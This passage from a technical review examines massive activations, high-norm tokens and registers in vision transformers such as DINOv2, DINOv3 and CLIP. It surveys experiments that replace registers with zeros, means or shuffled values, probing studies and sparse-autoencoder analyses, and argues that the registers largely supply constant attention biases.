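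The final LayerNorm can remove the spike by applying a small gain to the affected channel. But all tokens share the same gains, so rescaling cannot correct this patch's other entries, which stay ten times weaker than those of an ordinary patch. Rescaling works much better for an outlier channel, which is large in every token, because all patches then shrink by the same factor and any layer trained on the features can compensate.

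**Discarding** the token that holds the large value lets a model keep that value until the end without harming the patches. Darcet and colleagues compared DINOv2's output norms with and without four registers and found that, with registers, all the high-norm tokens were registers. The loss doesn't use the registers' final state, so training doesn't directly push their norms down. Test-time registers work in the same way. In OpenCLIP, the added token still has a high norm after the last block and is then discarded.

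#### The outlier channels of DINOv3

DINOv3 uses two of these methods at once. When Siméoni and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version without registers, high-norm patches appeared in the sky and other plain areas. Adding four registers removed these high norms and made the norms stable across patches, but a small number of channels had very large values in every patch of every image. These values grew with depth and peaked at the output, so no late block cancelled them. They also grew during training.

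The final LayerNorm had learned to scale these channels down strongly. This greatly affects any method that compares patches. Suppose every patch has 300 in the same channel and random entries of 1 or −1 elsewhere. Before LayerNorm, two unrelated patches have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After a LayerNorm with a gain of 0.03 in that channel, the similarity falls to about 0.07, and the patches' differences in the other channels become visible.

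When Siméoni's group penalised large values in these channels during training, the model got worse, but removing the channels from the finished model changed little. The group concluded that the channels play a significant role during training but mostly carry trivial information. However, the penalty could have made the model worse by disturbing training in some other way. And if the group removed the channels at the output, we would expect a small effect, because the final LayerNorm had already reduced them.

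### Using features from intermediate layers

Many applications take features from a layer before the last. In DINOv3, accuracy on classification and segmentation rises steadily with depth, but depth estimation, tracking and 3D matching work best around layer 32, before the end of the network. The gain over the last layer is small, so Siméoni and colleagues recommend using the last layer by default, with the final LayerNorm applied.

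For earlier layers, they advise against reusing the final LayerNorm, because its gains fit the statistics of the last layer and reusing it made results worse on some tasks. They instead suggest principal component analysis or batch normalisation, which centres and rescales each channel using its average and spread over many patches and images. They used batch normalisation for segmentation and depth estimation from intermediate layers. Even at the last layer, whether to apply the LayerNorm can depend on the model. Some of the models they compared did badly on 3D matching with it, so they tested each model with and without it and reported the better result.

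This advice assumes that registers have already dealt with the high-norm patches. Batch normalisation suits an outlier channel but not a massive activation:

- **Outlier channel.** If the channel is 299 or 301 in every patch, its average is 300 and its spread is 1. Batch normalisation turns the values into −1 and 1, and the channel becomes as useful as any other.
- **Massive activation.** If the channel is 300 in 2 percent of patches and 1 or −1 in the rest, its average is about 6 and its spread about 42. The affected patches come out at 7, and all the others are squeezed between −0.17 and −0.12.

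Principal component analysis has the same weakness. The channel with massive activations has a variance of about 1,760, compared with 1 for an ordinary channel, so the first component would mainly separate the affected patches from the rest.

For a model without registers, it is therefore worth plotting the patch norms at the exact layer in use. Clean norms at the output don't guarantee clean norms at earlier layers. In DINOv2 ViT-L, for example, the features contain the large values after blocks 18 to 23 but not after block 24. If some patches have unusually large norms, the user can exclude them before computing statistics, fill them in from their neighbours, or move the large values into a test-time register. The large values can also affect attention maps, even those from the last block, because that block's attention layer takes its input from the residual stream before the values are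 removed.

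## Constant biases in attention

Between the block that creates a massive activation and the block that removes it, every attention layer processes the token that carries it. Sun and colleagues argue that each of these layers uses that token to add a fixed vector to the other tokens, the same one for every image, much as a linear layer $y=Wx+b$ adds its bias $b$. If they are right, replacing the massive activations with their averages over many images should have almost no effect, while removing them should harm the model's performance.

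### From a large channel to an attention sink

Suppose a patch has one very large positive entry, in channel $c$ of $d$ channels. LayerNorm turns that entry into about $\sqrt d$ and shrinks the others towards zero, as in the worked example with the entry of 300. With the learned gains $g$ and biases $b$ included, the next attention layer receives approximately

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\approx\sqrt d\,g_c\,e_c+b$$

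where $e_c$ has a 1 in channel $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by a head's key and value matrices gives

$$k^*\approx\sqrt d\,g_c\,W_Ke_c+W_Kb,\qquad v^*\approx\sqrt d\,g_c\,W_Ve_c+W_Vb$$

The product $W_Ke_c$ is column $c$ of the key matrix. The right-hand side contains only learned weights, so it doesn't depend on the patch's content or the exact size of the massive activation. The approximation is fairly good. In the worked example, the remaining entries have a combined norm of about a tenth of the large entry's size.

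The patch's fixed key $k^*$ attracts attention only from queries that point partly in its direction, since the score that token $i$ gives the patch is $q_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_k}$. For the patch to become a sink, most queries in the head must therefore share a component along $k^*$. The biases in LayerNorm and in the query projection can easily supply this component, because they add the same vector to every query.

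A token can draw much of the attention without a very high attention score. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, Sun's group found that the average scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. In a hypothetical image of 256 patches, if one patch scores 1 and the other 255 score −4, the softmax gives the first patch 37 percent of the attention and each of the others 0.25 percent.

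Every later layer has its own key and value matrices, so a single token can supply a different constant to every head that reads it, even if the token itself does not change. In CLIP ViT-L, layer 13 is followed by 176 heads, 16 in each of 11 blocks.

### Measurements in a CLIP encoder

Yin, Wu and colleagues (*Bifocal*, 2026) measured this effect while looking for a way to prune unneeded image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that uses a CLIP image encoder. Many pruning methods keep the patches that receive the most [CLS] attention, so the group wanted to know how much of that attention reflects a patch's norm instead of its content.

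They split each normalised patch $z_j$ into a part along the direction $v$ that high-norm patches share (here a direction, not a value vector) and a part at right angles to it, $u_j$:

$$z_j=\lVert z\rVert\left(\rho_j\,v+\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}\;u_j\right)$$

The number $\rho_j$ is the cosine between the patch and the shared direction. It is close to 1 for a patch with a massive activation. Because keys and scores are linear in $z_j$, the score that [CLS] gives the patch also splits in two, and the softmax turns the sum into a product:

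$$\text{score}_j=G\rho_j+g_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{G\rho_j}\,e^{g_j}}{\sum_m e^{G\rho_m}\,e^{g_m}}$$

$G$ is the same for every patch in the image, and $g_j$ depends on the patch's content. LayerNorm has removed the patch's length by this point, but a large norm still affects attention because it produces a high $\rho_j$. If two patches have equal content scores and $G=3$, a patch with $\rho_j=1$ gets 17 times the attention of one with $\rho_j=0.05$. The sign and size of $G$ vary between heads, so some heads may avoid high-norm patches.

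The content score depends partly on the norm because it contains the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}$. At $\rho_j=0.99$ that factor is 0.14, so a high-norm patch receives a score close to $G$ almost regardless of what it shows.

The group checked this on four sets of images. Of the 576 patches in each image, they compared the eight with the highest norms to the rest, then took the median over the images in each set.

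| Measurement | Range over the four sets |
|---|---|
| Share of [CLS] attention that the eight patches receive | 17–22% |
| Their average attention, relative to an ordinary patch | 14–19 times |
| Cosine between the high-norm directions of different images | 0.96 |
| Variation in attention scores that $\rho_j$ explains | 59–67% |
| Variation in attention scores that the norm itself explains | 14–18% |

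The cosine of 0.96 supports the claim that the key is nearly fixed. The last two rows fit the mechanism, since attention follows a patch's direction after LayerNorm much more closely than its original length. The effect extends beyond the eight patches. In three of the four sets, the correlation between norm and attention was 0.53 or 0.54, and excluding those patches lowered it only to 0.48 or 0.49.

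These are correlations, and something else about background patches could attract attention to them. That is unlikely in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L, because when experiments moved high norms to random patches, [CLS] attention moved too. The corner patches of DINOv2 Base are an exception. They become sinks before their norms grow, so something other than a massive activation must make their keys attract attention.

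### The attention output as a constant plus a remainder

Let $C$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. Sun's group split a head's output at token $i$ into the part that comes from $C$ and the part that comes from all other tokens. If the tokens in $C$ share the value $v^*$, the split becomes

$$\sum_{j\in C}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\notin C}a_{ij}v_j\;\approx\;\alpha_i\,v^*+(1-\alpha_i)\,\bar v_i$$

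Here $\alpha_i$ is the total weight that token $i$ gives to $C$, and $\bar v_i$ is the average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one.

The first term is constant only if $\alpha_i$ is about the same for every token and every image. Otherwise its direction is fixed but its size varies. Its size also depends on the length of $v^*$, which may be close to zero in some heads. A larger $\alpha_i$ also scales down what the head collects from the rest of the image, so at $\alpha_i=0.9$ only a tenth of $\bar v_i$ remains.

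Both conditions seem to hold in LLaMA2-7B. Sun and colleagues plotted the first term for four unrelated prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30. Within each layer, the term looked almost the same at every token and in every prompt.

For images, Jiang and colleagues applied the same split to the last attention layer of DINOv2 ViT-L, after moving the massive activations into test-time registers. To test whether several registers add anything that one doesn't, they spread the register neurons' activity over two registers. The contribution of the two registers to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the contribution from one. With five registers, the similarity was still 0.985.

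They then tried to replace the four trained registers of a different DINOv2 model with one token, taking the largest of the four values in magnitude for each channel. This token's contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the original. That is high for vectors with so many entries, but the angle between them is still 33 degrees, so trained registers probably do something besides holding a few large values. Neither comparison measures how much the contribution changes between images, which is what the constant-bias account is about. The replacement experiments below test that more directly.

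### Attention with explicit biases

If a network makes massive activations in order to obtain a constant key and value, supplying them directly should make massive activations unnecessary. Sun's group gave every head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v')=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

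Each query can now attend to one extra position, and the head adds $v'$ to its output, scaled by the attention weight on that position. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that this can replace standard attention without changes to the rest of the network.

The group trained three versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on about 2 billion tokens of text each: the standard model, one with a learned token at the start of every text, and one with explicit biases. All three predicted text equally well. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with explicit biases, where most attention went to $k'$ even in the first layer.

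The learned starting token resembles a register, so it makes sense that it didn't prevent massive activations. For its key to attract attention, a token in the residual stream must still stand out from the others after LayerNorm, and a massive activation is one way to achieve that. Similarly, in DINOv2 ViT-g with registers, the massive activations move into a register rather than disappearing. An explicit $k'$ enters each head directly, so it can attract attention without a massive activation.

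Three other modifications failed to remove massive activations:

- **An extra key and value fixed at zero.** This gives attention somewhere to go but adds nothing to the output.
- **A learned vector added to the attention output.** This supplies a constant, but in the same amount at every token.
- **An extra learned entry in every query and key.** This changes the scores but adds no new place for attention to go.

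If the network needed only a constant, the second modification should have worked, because it added one to the output. Of the four designs, only the successful one lets the amount of a learned constant vary with the query. "Constant bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the massive activations provide, at least in GPT-2. None of the studies discussed here includes the equivalent training experiment for a vision transformer, but three groups have tested fixed values in already trained ones.

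### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their average

Sun and colleagues first ran the basic test on language models. In LLaMA2-7B, they changed four massive activations at layer 2, where such activations first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, but setting them to their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.94 percent. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect.

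They repeated the test on CLIP ViT-L, again at the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 13). They replaced the two largest activations and measured how well the model classified ImageNet images without further training. Accuracy dropped significantly when they set the activations to zero and hardly at all when they set them to their average values. The model's accuracy evidently depends on these two values being large, but not on their varying from image to image.

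The experiment fixes only two entries, so the token's other 1,022 channels could still carry information about the image, though LayerNorm weakens them. The location of the massive activations also still depends on the image, because the experiment changes their values but not the patches where they appear. Showing that the whole token acts as a constant would require replacing all of it.

### Fixing every register to its average

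Registers make that stronger test easy because they sit at the same positions in every image. In DINOv2 models trained with four registers, Sun's group replaced each channel of each register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 ImageNet training images. The registers could then no longer carry information about the current image from one layer to the next.

They did the same with MAE's dummy token, in models whose classifier uses only the patch tokens.

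| Model | ImageNet accuracy, original (%) | With registers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| MAE ViT-B | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| MAE ViT-L | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| MAE ViT-H | 86.7 | 86.7 |

A register with fixed values has the same key and value in every image. A network with fixed registers therefore computes exactly the attention formula with explicit biases, where each register supplies one $k'$ and one $v'$ in each head. These models work just as well in that form, at least for classification.

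The DINOv2 ViT-g row is the most informative about massive activations. In that model they occur only in the third register, which receives most of [CLS]'s attention in the last layer. The MAE rows show that a register can act as a constant, but they can't show what massive activations do, because MAE ViT-B and ViT-L have none.

### Adding the constants to a finished model

Jiang's group ran the most direct test in a model without trained registers. They silenced the ten register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which removed the high norms from every layer. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent.

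They tried to make up for the loss with constants alone. In the model with a test-time register, they recorded the register's key and value in every attention head and averaged them over 1,000 images. They then inserted the averages as $k'$ and $v'$ and kept the register neurons silent. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, the attention maps were clean, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer.

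This experiment is the best evidence for the constant-bias account in vision transformers. It removes the massive activations, so they can't carry any information about individual images, yet a set of fixed vectors restores all the lost accuracy. It also shows that these vectors can be taken from a model that already has massive activations, so they don't have to be learned in training.

The result covers only one model and one task. Zero-shot classification depends only on the final summary of the image, so the test doesn't show whether constants are enough for tasks that use every patch, such as segmentation. Applying the same edit to DINOv2 ViT-L and measuring its performance on segmentation and depth estimation would test this.

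### Why setting registers to zero misleads

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, by Felipe Parodi, Jordan Matelsky and Melanie Segado, covers more tasks and more kinds of replacement. The study uses small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers and of DINOv3, which also has four. After each block, the researchers replaced the registers in one of four ways:

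- **Zeros** in every channel.
- **The mean** for that layer, from 5,000 ImageNet images.
- **Noise**, meaning random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real values in each channel.
- **Shuffled registers**, taken from other images in the same batch.

They measured the effect on three tasks. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on the [CLS] output of 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 10,000. For correspondence, they matched patches between two views of the same image. For segmentation, they used a linear classifier to label each patch of the Pascal VOC images. The table gives the results for the small models, in percent.

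| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: correspondence | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

The three replacements other than zeros also destroy or scramble the information in DINOv3's registers, yet performance stays within about one point of the original. Only zeros cause a large drop, so testing zeros alone would make that information seem essential. The base models showed the same pattern. In DINOv3 ViT-B, zeros cut classification accuracy from 73.3 to 36.8 percent, while each of the other replacements gave 73.4.

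Zeroing a register is misleading because it erases the constant along with whatever the register held about the image. LayerNorm turns a vector of zeros into its own bias $b$, so the key becomes $W_Kb$ and loses the part that normally attracts queries. In DINOv3 ViT-S, [CLS] gives the registers about 29 percent of its attention in the last layer. If all of that attention moved to the other tokens, each of their weights would rise by about 40 percent, and the head's output would become a mixture that later layers never received in training, so those layers would pass on the error.

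The attention measurements fit this explanation. Parodi and colleagues compared attention before and after each change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the last layer of DINOv3 ViT-S, the divergence was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with means. With zeros, it started at 0 in the first layer and grew with depth, as an accumulating error would.

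#### How much each replacement proves

Shuffling is the most demanding of the three controls because it replaces an image's registers with real ones from other images. If the model used its registers to classify an image of a dog, a register from an image of a ship should push it towards the wrong answer, whereas a mean register would only remove the information. Shuffling didn't reduce classification accuracy in either model, even though a linear probe can read an image's class from individual registers.

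This control has one gap, because the researchers shuffled the registers separately at each layer. A dog image might receive a register from a ship image at one layer and from a bicycle image at the next, and these conflicting errors may do less harm than a consistent one. Taking all of an image's registers from the same other image at every layer would close the gap.

The researchers also measured how much the replacements changed the patch tokens. In DINOv2, patch tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.96 with their original versions, compared with 0.61 after zeroing. In DINOv3 the similarity was 0.998 or higher, so the replacements barely changed the patches. That makes the DINOv3 result less useful as a test of whether the tasks can tolerate altered features, but it still supports the constant-bias account because it means the registers contribute almost the same thing to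 the patches whatever the image.

As a control, zeroing four random patches lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 in the base models, so the damage isn't a general result of zeroing four tokens. Replacing [CLS] with its mean reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This is weak evidence for the conclusion Parodi's group draw from it, that [CLS], unlike the registers, holds content specific to the image. The conclusion is surely true, but almost any model would give the same result, because the classifier reads [CLS] after the last block and can't do better than chance if that vector is identical for every image.

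The study bases one of its own conclusions on zeroing. In the small DINOv2 model without registers, zeroing [CLS] cut segmentation from 70.8 to 33.7 percent, but in the version with registers the drop was less than 1 point. The researchers infer that registers remove the patches' dependence on [CLS]. This inference is open to the objection they raise about registers, because in a model without them [CLS] may be the token that supplies the constant, and zeroing would remove it. Replacing [CLS] with its mean and measuring segmentation would show whether the patches depended on its content.

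These results all come from frozen models with simple classifiers on top, so registers could still carry useful information when the whole model is fine-tuned. They are also better evidence about registers than about massive activations, because some small models, such as DINOv2 ViT-S without registers, have no massive activations. The conclusion applies most safely to massive activations in large models such as DINOv2 ViT-g, where a register is known to hold them.

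The warning about zeros also applies to the earlier experiments. The accuracy drop in CLIP ViT-L and the 15.7 points lost in OpenCLIP show only that these models can't run normally without their massive activations. The evidence for what the activations provide comes from the second half of each experiment, when the researchers put a constant back and accuracy returned.

### Resistance to adversarial attacks

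Fahradyan and colleagues give large activations a different job: keeping neurons away from the thresholds at which they switch on or off. The loss of stability after they zeroed the four largest activations in ViT-Tiny came with a loss of ordinary accuracy:

| ViT-Tiny | Accuracy (%) | Predictions that an attack left unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.88 | 39.84 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38 | 21.88 |
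| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72 | 38.75 |

For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to the threshold is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If $w$ has length 1 and gives a weight of 0.1 to a channel whose value is 300, that channel alone puts the input 30 units from the threshold, so a change of length 1 in the other channels can't move the input to the threshold.

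The proof leaves out attention and normalisation, but its argument can still hold with normalisation as long as the image change doesn't noticeably alter the massive activation itself. LayerNorm would cut the 300 to about 32 and the distance to about 3, but it would also divide the change in the other channels by the same factor of about 9.4, so the distance would still be about 30 times the size of the change.

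This account is compatible with a constant bias, since a large value that is the same in every image could hold neurons on one side of their thresholds as well as one that varies. But the effect occurs in the MLPs rather than through attention. In the group's ViT-Small, the large values are in [CLS] and the MLPs receive them directly, so the protection doesn't depend on other tokens attending to [CLS].

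The zeroing experiment can't establish the account, for the same reason as with registers. Removing four large values gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, and a model that has lost 12.5 points of accuracy is probably less confident in its remaining predictions. An attack could then change those predictions more easily even if distances to the thresholds didn't matter. The researchers did not test replacing the large activations with their averages.

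That condition matters more here than in CLIP because the large values may not be constant in these models. In a small residual MLP trained on handwritten digits, the group found large activations in the same channels for images of the same digit but in different channels for different digits. Those activations identify the class, which a fixed bias can't do. If [CLS] in the small vision transformers works the same way, averaging over all images should reduce accuracy about as much as zeroing does. If [CLS] instead holds a constant, averaging should preserve both accuracy and stability.

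## Do they store information about the whole image?

Registers could still hold information about the image in the several models that perform just as well when researchers replace their registers with averages. Darcet and colleagues hypothesize that models recycle redundant patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Retrieval is much harder to demonstrate than storage because it requires a later layer to read and use the information, whereas storage requires only that the information be present.

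### Reading an image's class from one token

To test whether tokens store information about the whole image, Darcet's group ran images through DINOv2 ViT-g and picked one high-norm or ordinary output patch token from each. They trained a linear probe to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives the accuracy in percent on six of their 14 datasets, with [CLS] for comparison.

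| Dataset | [CLS] | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Birds (CUB) | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Flowers | 99.7 | 99.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The gap is widest where the classes differ in small details, such as models of aircraft. A high-norm token usually comes from plain background, so its information about the aircraft must have arrived through attention. Ordinary patches also receive some information from elsewhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, they do almost as well as [CLS].

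The ImageNet gap is only 3.2 points, but later studies found larger gaps. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiment on several models. Jiang and colleagues tested DINOv2 ViT-L and used the image's centre patch as their ordinary patch, which is a demanding comparison because the centre often shows the object.

| Model | Study | [CLS] | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
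| DINOv2 ViT-g | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.6 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Jiang and colleagues | 85.6 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| DeiT-III Medium | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 81.1 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| OpenCLIP Base | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 75.8 | 69.5 | 59.2 |

The result doesn't hold for every architecture. High-norm tokens scored only 2 points higher than ordinary tokens in the hierarchical model Swin-S, and 6 points lower in PVT-b2.

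Registers take over the role of storing information about the whole image, along with the high norms. Darcet's group compared two similar models, one without registers and one with a single register, on the Aircraft dataset. A high-norm patch in the first model gave 73.3 percent accuracy, and the register in the second gave 71.1 percent. Ordinary patches gave about 15 percent in both models.

The same is true of test-time registers, which are added to an already trained model. On ImageNet, a probe on the test-time register of DINOv2 ViT-L reached 84.5 percent accuracy, the same as on a high-norm patch and slightly more than the 83.1 percent from a trained register. The test-time register doesn't correspond to any patch, so any information it holds about the image must come from other tokens. Initializing it with random numbers or the average patch instead of zeros changed the accuracy by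 at most 0.1 points.

Tokens with massive activations could accumulate information about the whole image even if no later layer used it. Once a token has a massive activation, LayerNorm makes its input to the next layer almost the same for every image, so its queries are almost the same too. In each later block, attention therefore adds a weighted average of the other tokens' values to its residual stream, much as it does for [CLS].

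One could test whether the massive activation matters by adding a second blank token to the same model, leaving the register neurons inactive there, and probing it. If this token also reached about 84 percent, any spare token would collect this information, with or without a high norm.

### Losing the patch's own content

The hypothesis also implies that a recycled token loses what it held about its own patch. Darcet's group trained linear probes to recover each patch's position and pixels from its output token in DINOv2 ViT-g:

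| What the probe recovers | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average position error, in patches | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |

The higher reconstruction error is striking because plain patches should be easy to reconstruct. But the tokens keep some information about their position. Random guessing among 256 positions would be right 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for predictions from these tokens. High-norm patches favour certain positions, especially near the border, and some positions have one in more than 20 percent of images. Each image has about six high-norm patches, though, so a position that has one in 20 percent of images accounts for only about 3 percent of all high-norm patches. Always guessing that position would therefore fall far short of 22.8 percent.

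Baxevanakis and colleagues found a larger loss of position information in the same model, where a probe's accuracy fell from 45.5 percent for ordinary patches to 7.6 percent for high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium, reconstruction errors were more than 70 percent higher for high-norm patches, but the position probe was right less than 9 percent of the time for either kind. In OpenCLIP, it was slightly more accurate for high-norm patches (8.2 percent) than for ordinary ones (6.8 percent). The loss of exact position is therefore clear only in DINOv2, whose masked-patch objective rewards local detail.

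These probes compare patches that the model itself selected, which had little content to begin with. Jiang's group avoided this problem by moving high norms onto patches with important content. They used typographic attacks, in which writing the name of another object on a picture misleads CLIP. Their test set, RTA-100, has about 1,000 such images. For each image, they found the largest area of text with character-recognition software, then used the register neurons of OpenAI's CLIP to make the patches there high-norm.

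| Treatment of the text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Pixels replaced with the area's average colour | 7.6% |
| High norms moved onto the text patches | 7.5% |

Moving the high norms worked as well as painting over the text, although it changed only about 0.02 percent of the model's neurons. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the patches' information disappears from the computation and doesn't move to other tokens. Information about the text could have spread through attention before the norms rose, but evidently too little spread to affect most predictions.

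This is good causal evidence that a high norm suppresses a patch's own content, but it doesn't show that anything useful replaces that content. A token that only supplies a constant would suppress the text equally well, because LayerNorm would still shrink its other channels.

### Readable information need not be used

A probe is a new classifier with freely chosen weights, so it can amplify a weak signal that the network's later layers ignore. This objection applies especially to probes of high-norm tokens, because everything in those tokens except the massive activations reaches the later layers at reduced strength.

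The information may also be redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on different combinations of output tokens from DINOv2 models with four registers:

| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and the average patch | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], the average patch and the registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| The average patch and the registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

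Adding the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In the Large model, replacing [CLS] with the registers also barely reduced accuracy. Both results suggest that the registers largely duplicate the class information in [CLS].

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* reports that in the small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, the register with the most readable class information was also the one whose removal disturbed attention most. The researchers removed the register by setting it to zero, which also took away its constant part, so the disturbance doesn't show that the model used the class information.

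Supporters of the storage account could reply that a network can use information it doesn't need. If a register and [CLS] both encode that the image shows a dog, replacing the register leaves the copy in [CLS] intact, and accuracy won't fall even if [CLS] normally draws on both.

Darcet's group trained DINOv2 models with up to 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but ImageNet accuracy improved with more. This is further evidence that registers do more than supply a single constant, because extra registers should not have helped if that were all they did. However, the extra registers might have supplied different constants, so the result doesn't settle whether they store information about the image.

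### What [CLS] gathers in the last layer

A better test of use would measure what [CLS] receives from the registers while the network runs normally. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, come closest. They studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers and split what [CLS] receives in the last attention layer into a part from patches and a part from registers, much as Sun's group did for tokens with massive activations.

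In the Small and Base models, [CLS] attended mainly to patches. In the Large and giant models, it gave more weight to registers, though the split varied widely between images in the giant model.

They then kept only one part of the sum and compared the result with the full output, using a measure called centred kernel alignment. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of outputs, with one row per image, after subtracting the average over images. The measure is

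$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between each pair of images in the first set of outputs, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the second. The measure is 1 when the two sets of similarities match up to an overall scale. Subtracting the average removes anything that is the same in every image, so a constant contribution could not produce a high score.

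In the two smaller models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model it matched poorly, and the register part was closer to the full output. For one example image, the patch part had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were almost at right angles. A classifier trained on the full output also did poorly on the patch part alone in the two larger models. A clean attention map over the patches can therefore be a poor guide to what shaped the model's output.

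This is the strongest evidence for retrieval, because it shows that what [CLS] collects from the registers differs meaningfully between images. But the difference may not come from the registers' content. It could come from the attention weights on the registers, which depend on the [CLS] query, and [CLS] already holds a summary of the image. The giant model has 96 such weights, one for each of four registers in each of 24 heads. Even if the registers' values were the same in every image, changes in these weights could make the register part reflect information already in [CLS]. Recomputing the measure with the original weights, but with each register's values fixed at their averages, would separate the two explanations.

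[CLS] doesn't need image-specific content from the registers for classification, since the same giant model lost no accuracy when its registers were fixed to their averages. Lappe and Giese also found a likely source of the duplicate information. In the giant model without registers, [CLS] was already close to its final form before the last layer, and its final output depended mostly on that earlier state. In the three smaller models, [CLS] changed sharply in the last layer. The researchers suggest that very large models have enough capacity to finish summarising the image early. The summary can then be stored in repurposed patches, in registers or in [CLS] itself.

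#### Nearly identical vectors can still differ in content

SINDER reported that high-norm tokens point in almost the same direction in every image, which suggests that they hold nothing specific to the image. Lappe and Giese found the same for the giant model's highest-norm register, whose average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989 just before the last block. But a few enormous channels dominate this figure, so the other channels could still differ between images.

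If the register consists of a fixed part plus a part that varies at random between images, a cosine similarity of 0.9989 means that the varying part accounts for 0.11 percent of the register's squared length, so its own length is about 3.3 percent of the register's. The giant model has 1,536 channels, so LayerNorm with gains of 1 would give every token a length of about 39. The varying part would then have a length of about 1.3.

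A probe can easily amplify a signal of that size. The network could too, since its key and value matrices can ignore the largest channels, and its learned LayerNorm gains already scale those channels down. But all tokens share the same gains, so the gains can't make up for the extra shrinkage in this one token. Image-specific information can still pass through a high-norm token, but its signal starts out weaker than it would in other tokens.

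### Colour, lighting and blur

Even if registers mostly duplicate the class information in [CLS], they may still hold other facts about the image. One way to look for these facts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by looking at what activates it.

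Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2 Base with four registers. Some features were specific to registers and responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur.

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) tested whether another network could use information about the whole image from registers. A linear model that predicted an image's average colour from all its patch tokens explained 57.3 percent of the variance. Adding the image's own registers raised this to 66.3 percent, while adding registers from other images gave no gain on average.

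They also trained decoders to rebuild images from DINOv2's output. Registers made the rebuilt images slightly more accurate, and a decoder that received only registers recovered some colour and texture but few objects. They then combined registers from a recoloured copy of an image with patches from the original. The average colour of the rebuilt image moved about halfway towards that of the recoloured copy.

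These experiments show that registers hold usable details that are harder to extract from the patches. But a decoder trained for the purpose uses the registers, so the experiments don't show that DINOv2 itself retrieves this information.

#### High-norm patches in CLIP

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP models that have high-norm patches. They took two crops of each image, one patch apart, and compared where each feature was active in the region the crops shared. Some features stayed with the same visual content, while others moved elsewhere, as the high norms did. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average activation of these unstable features was 172 on high-norm patches and 3 on the rest.

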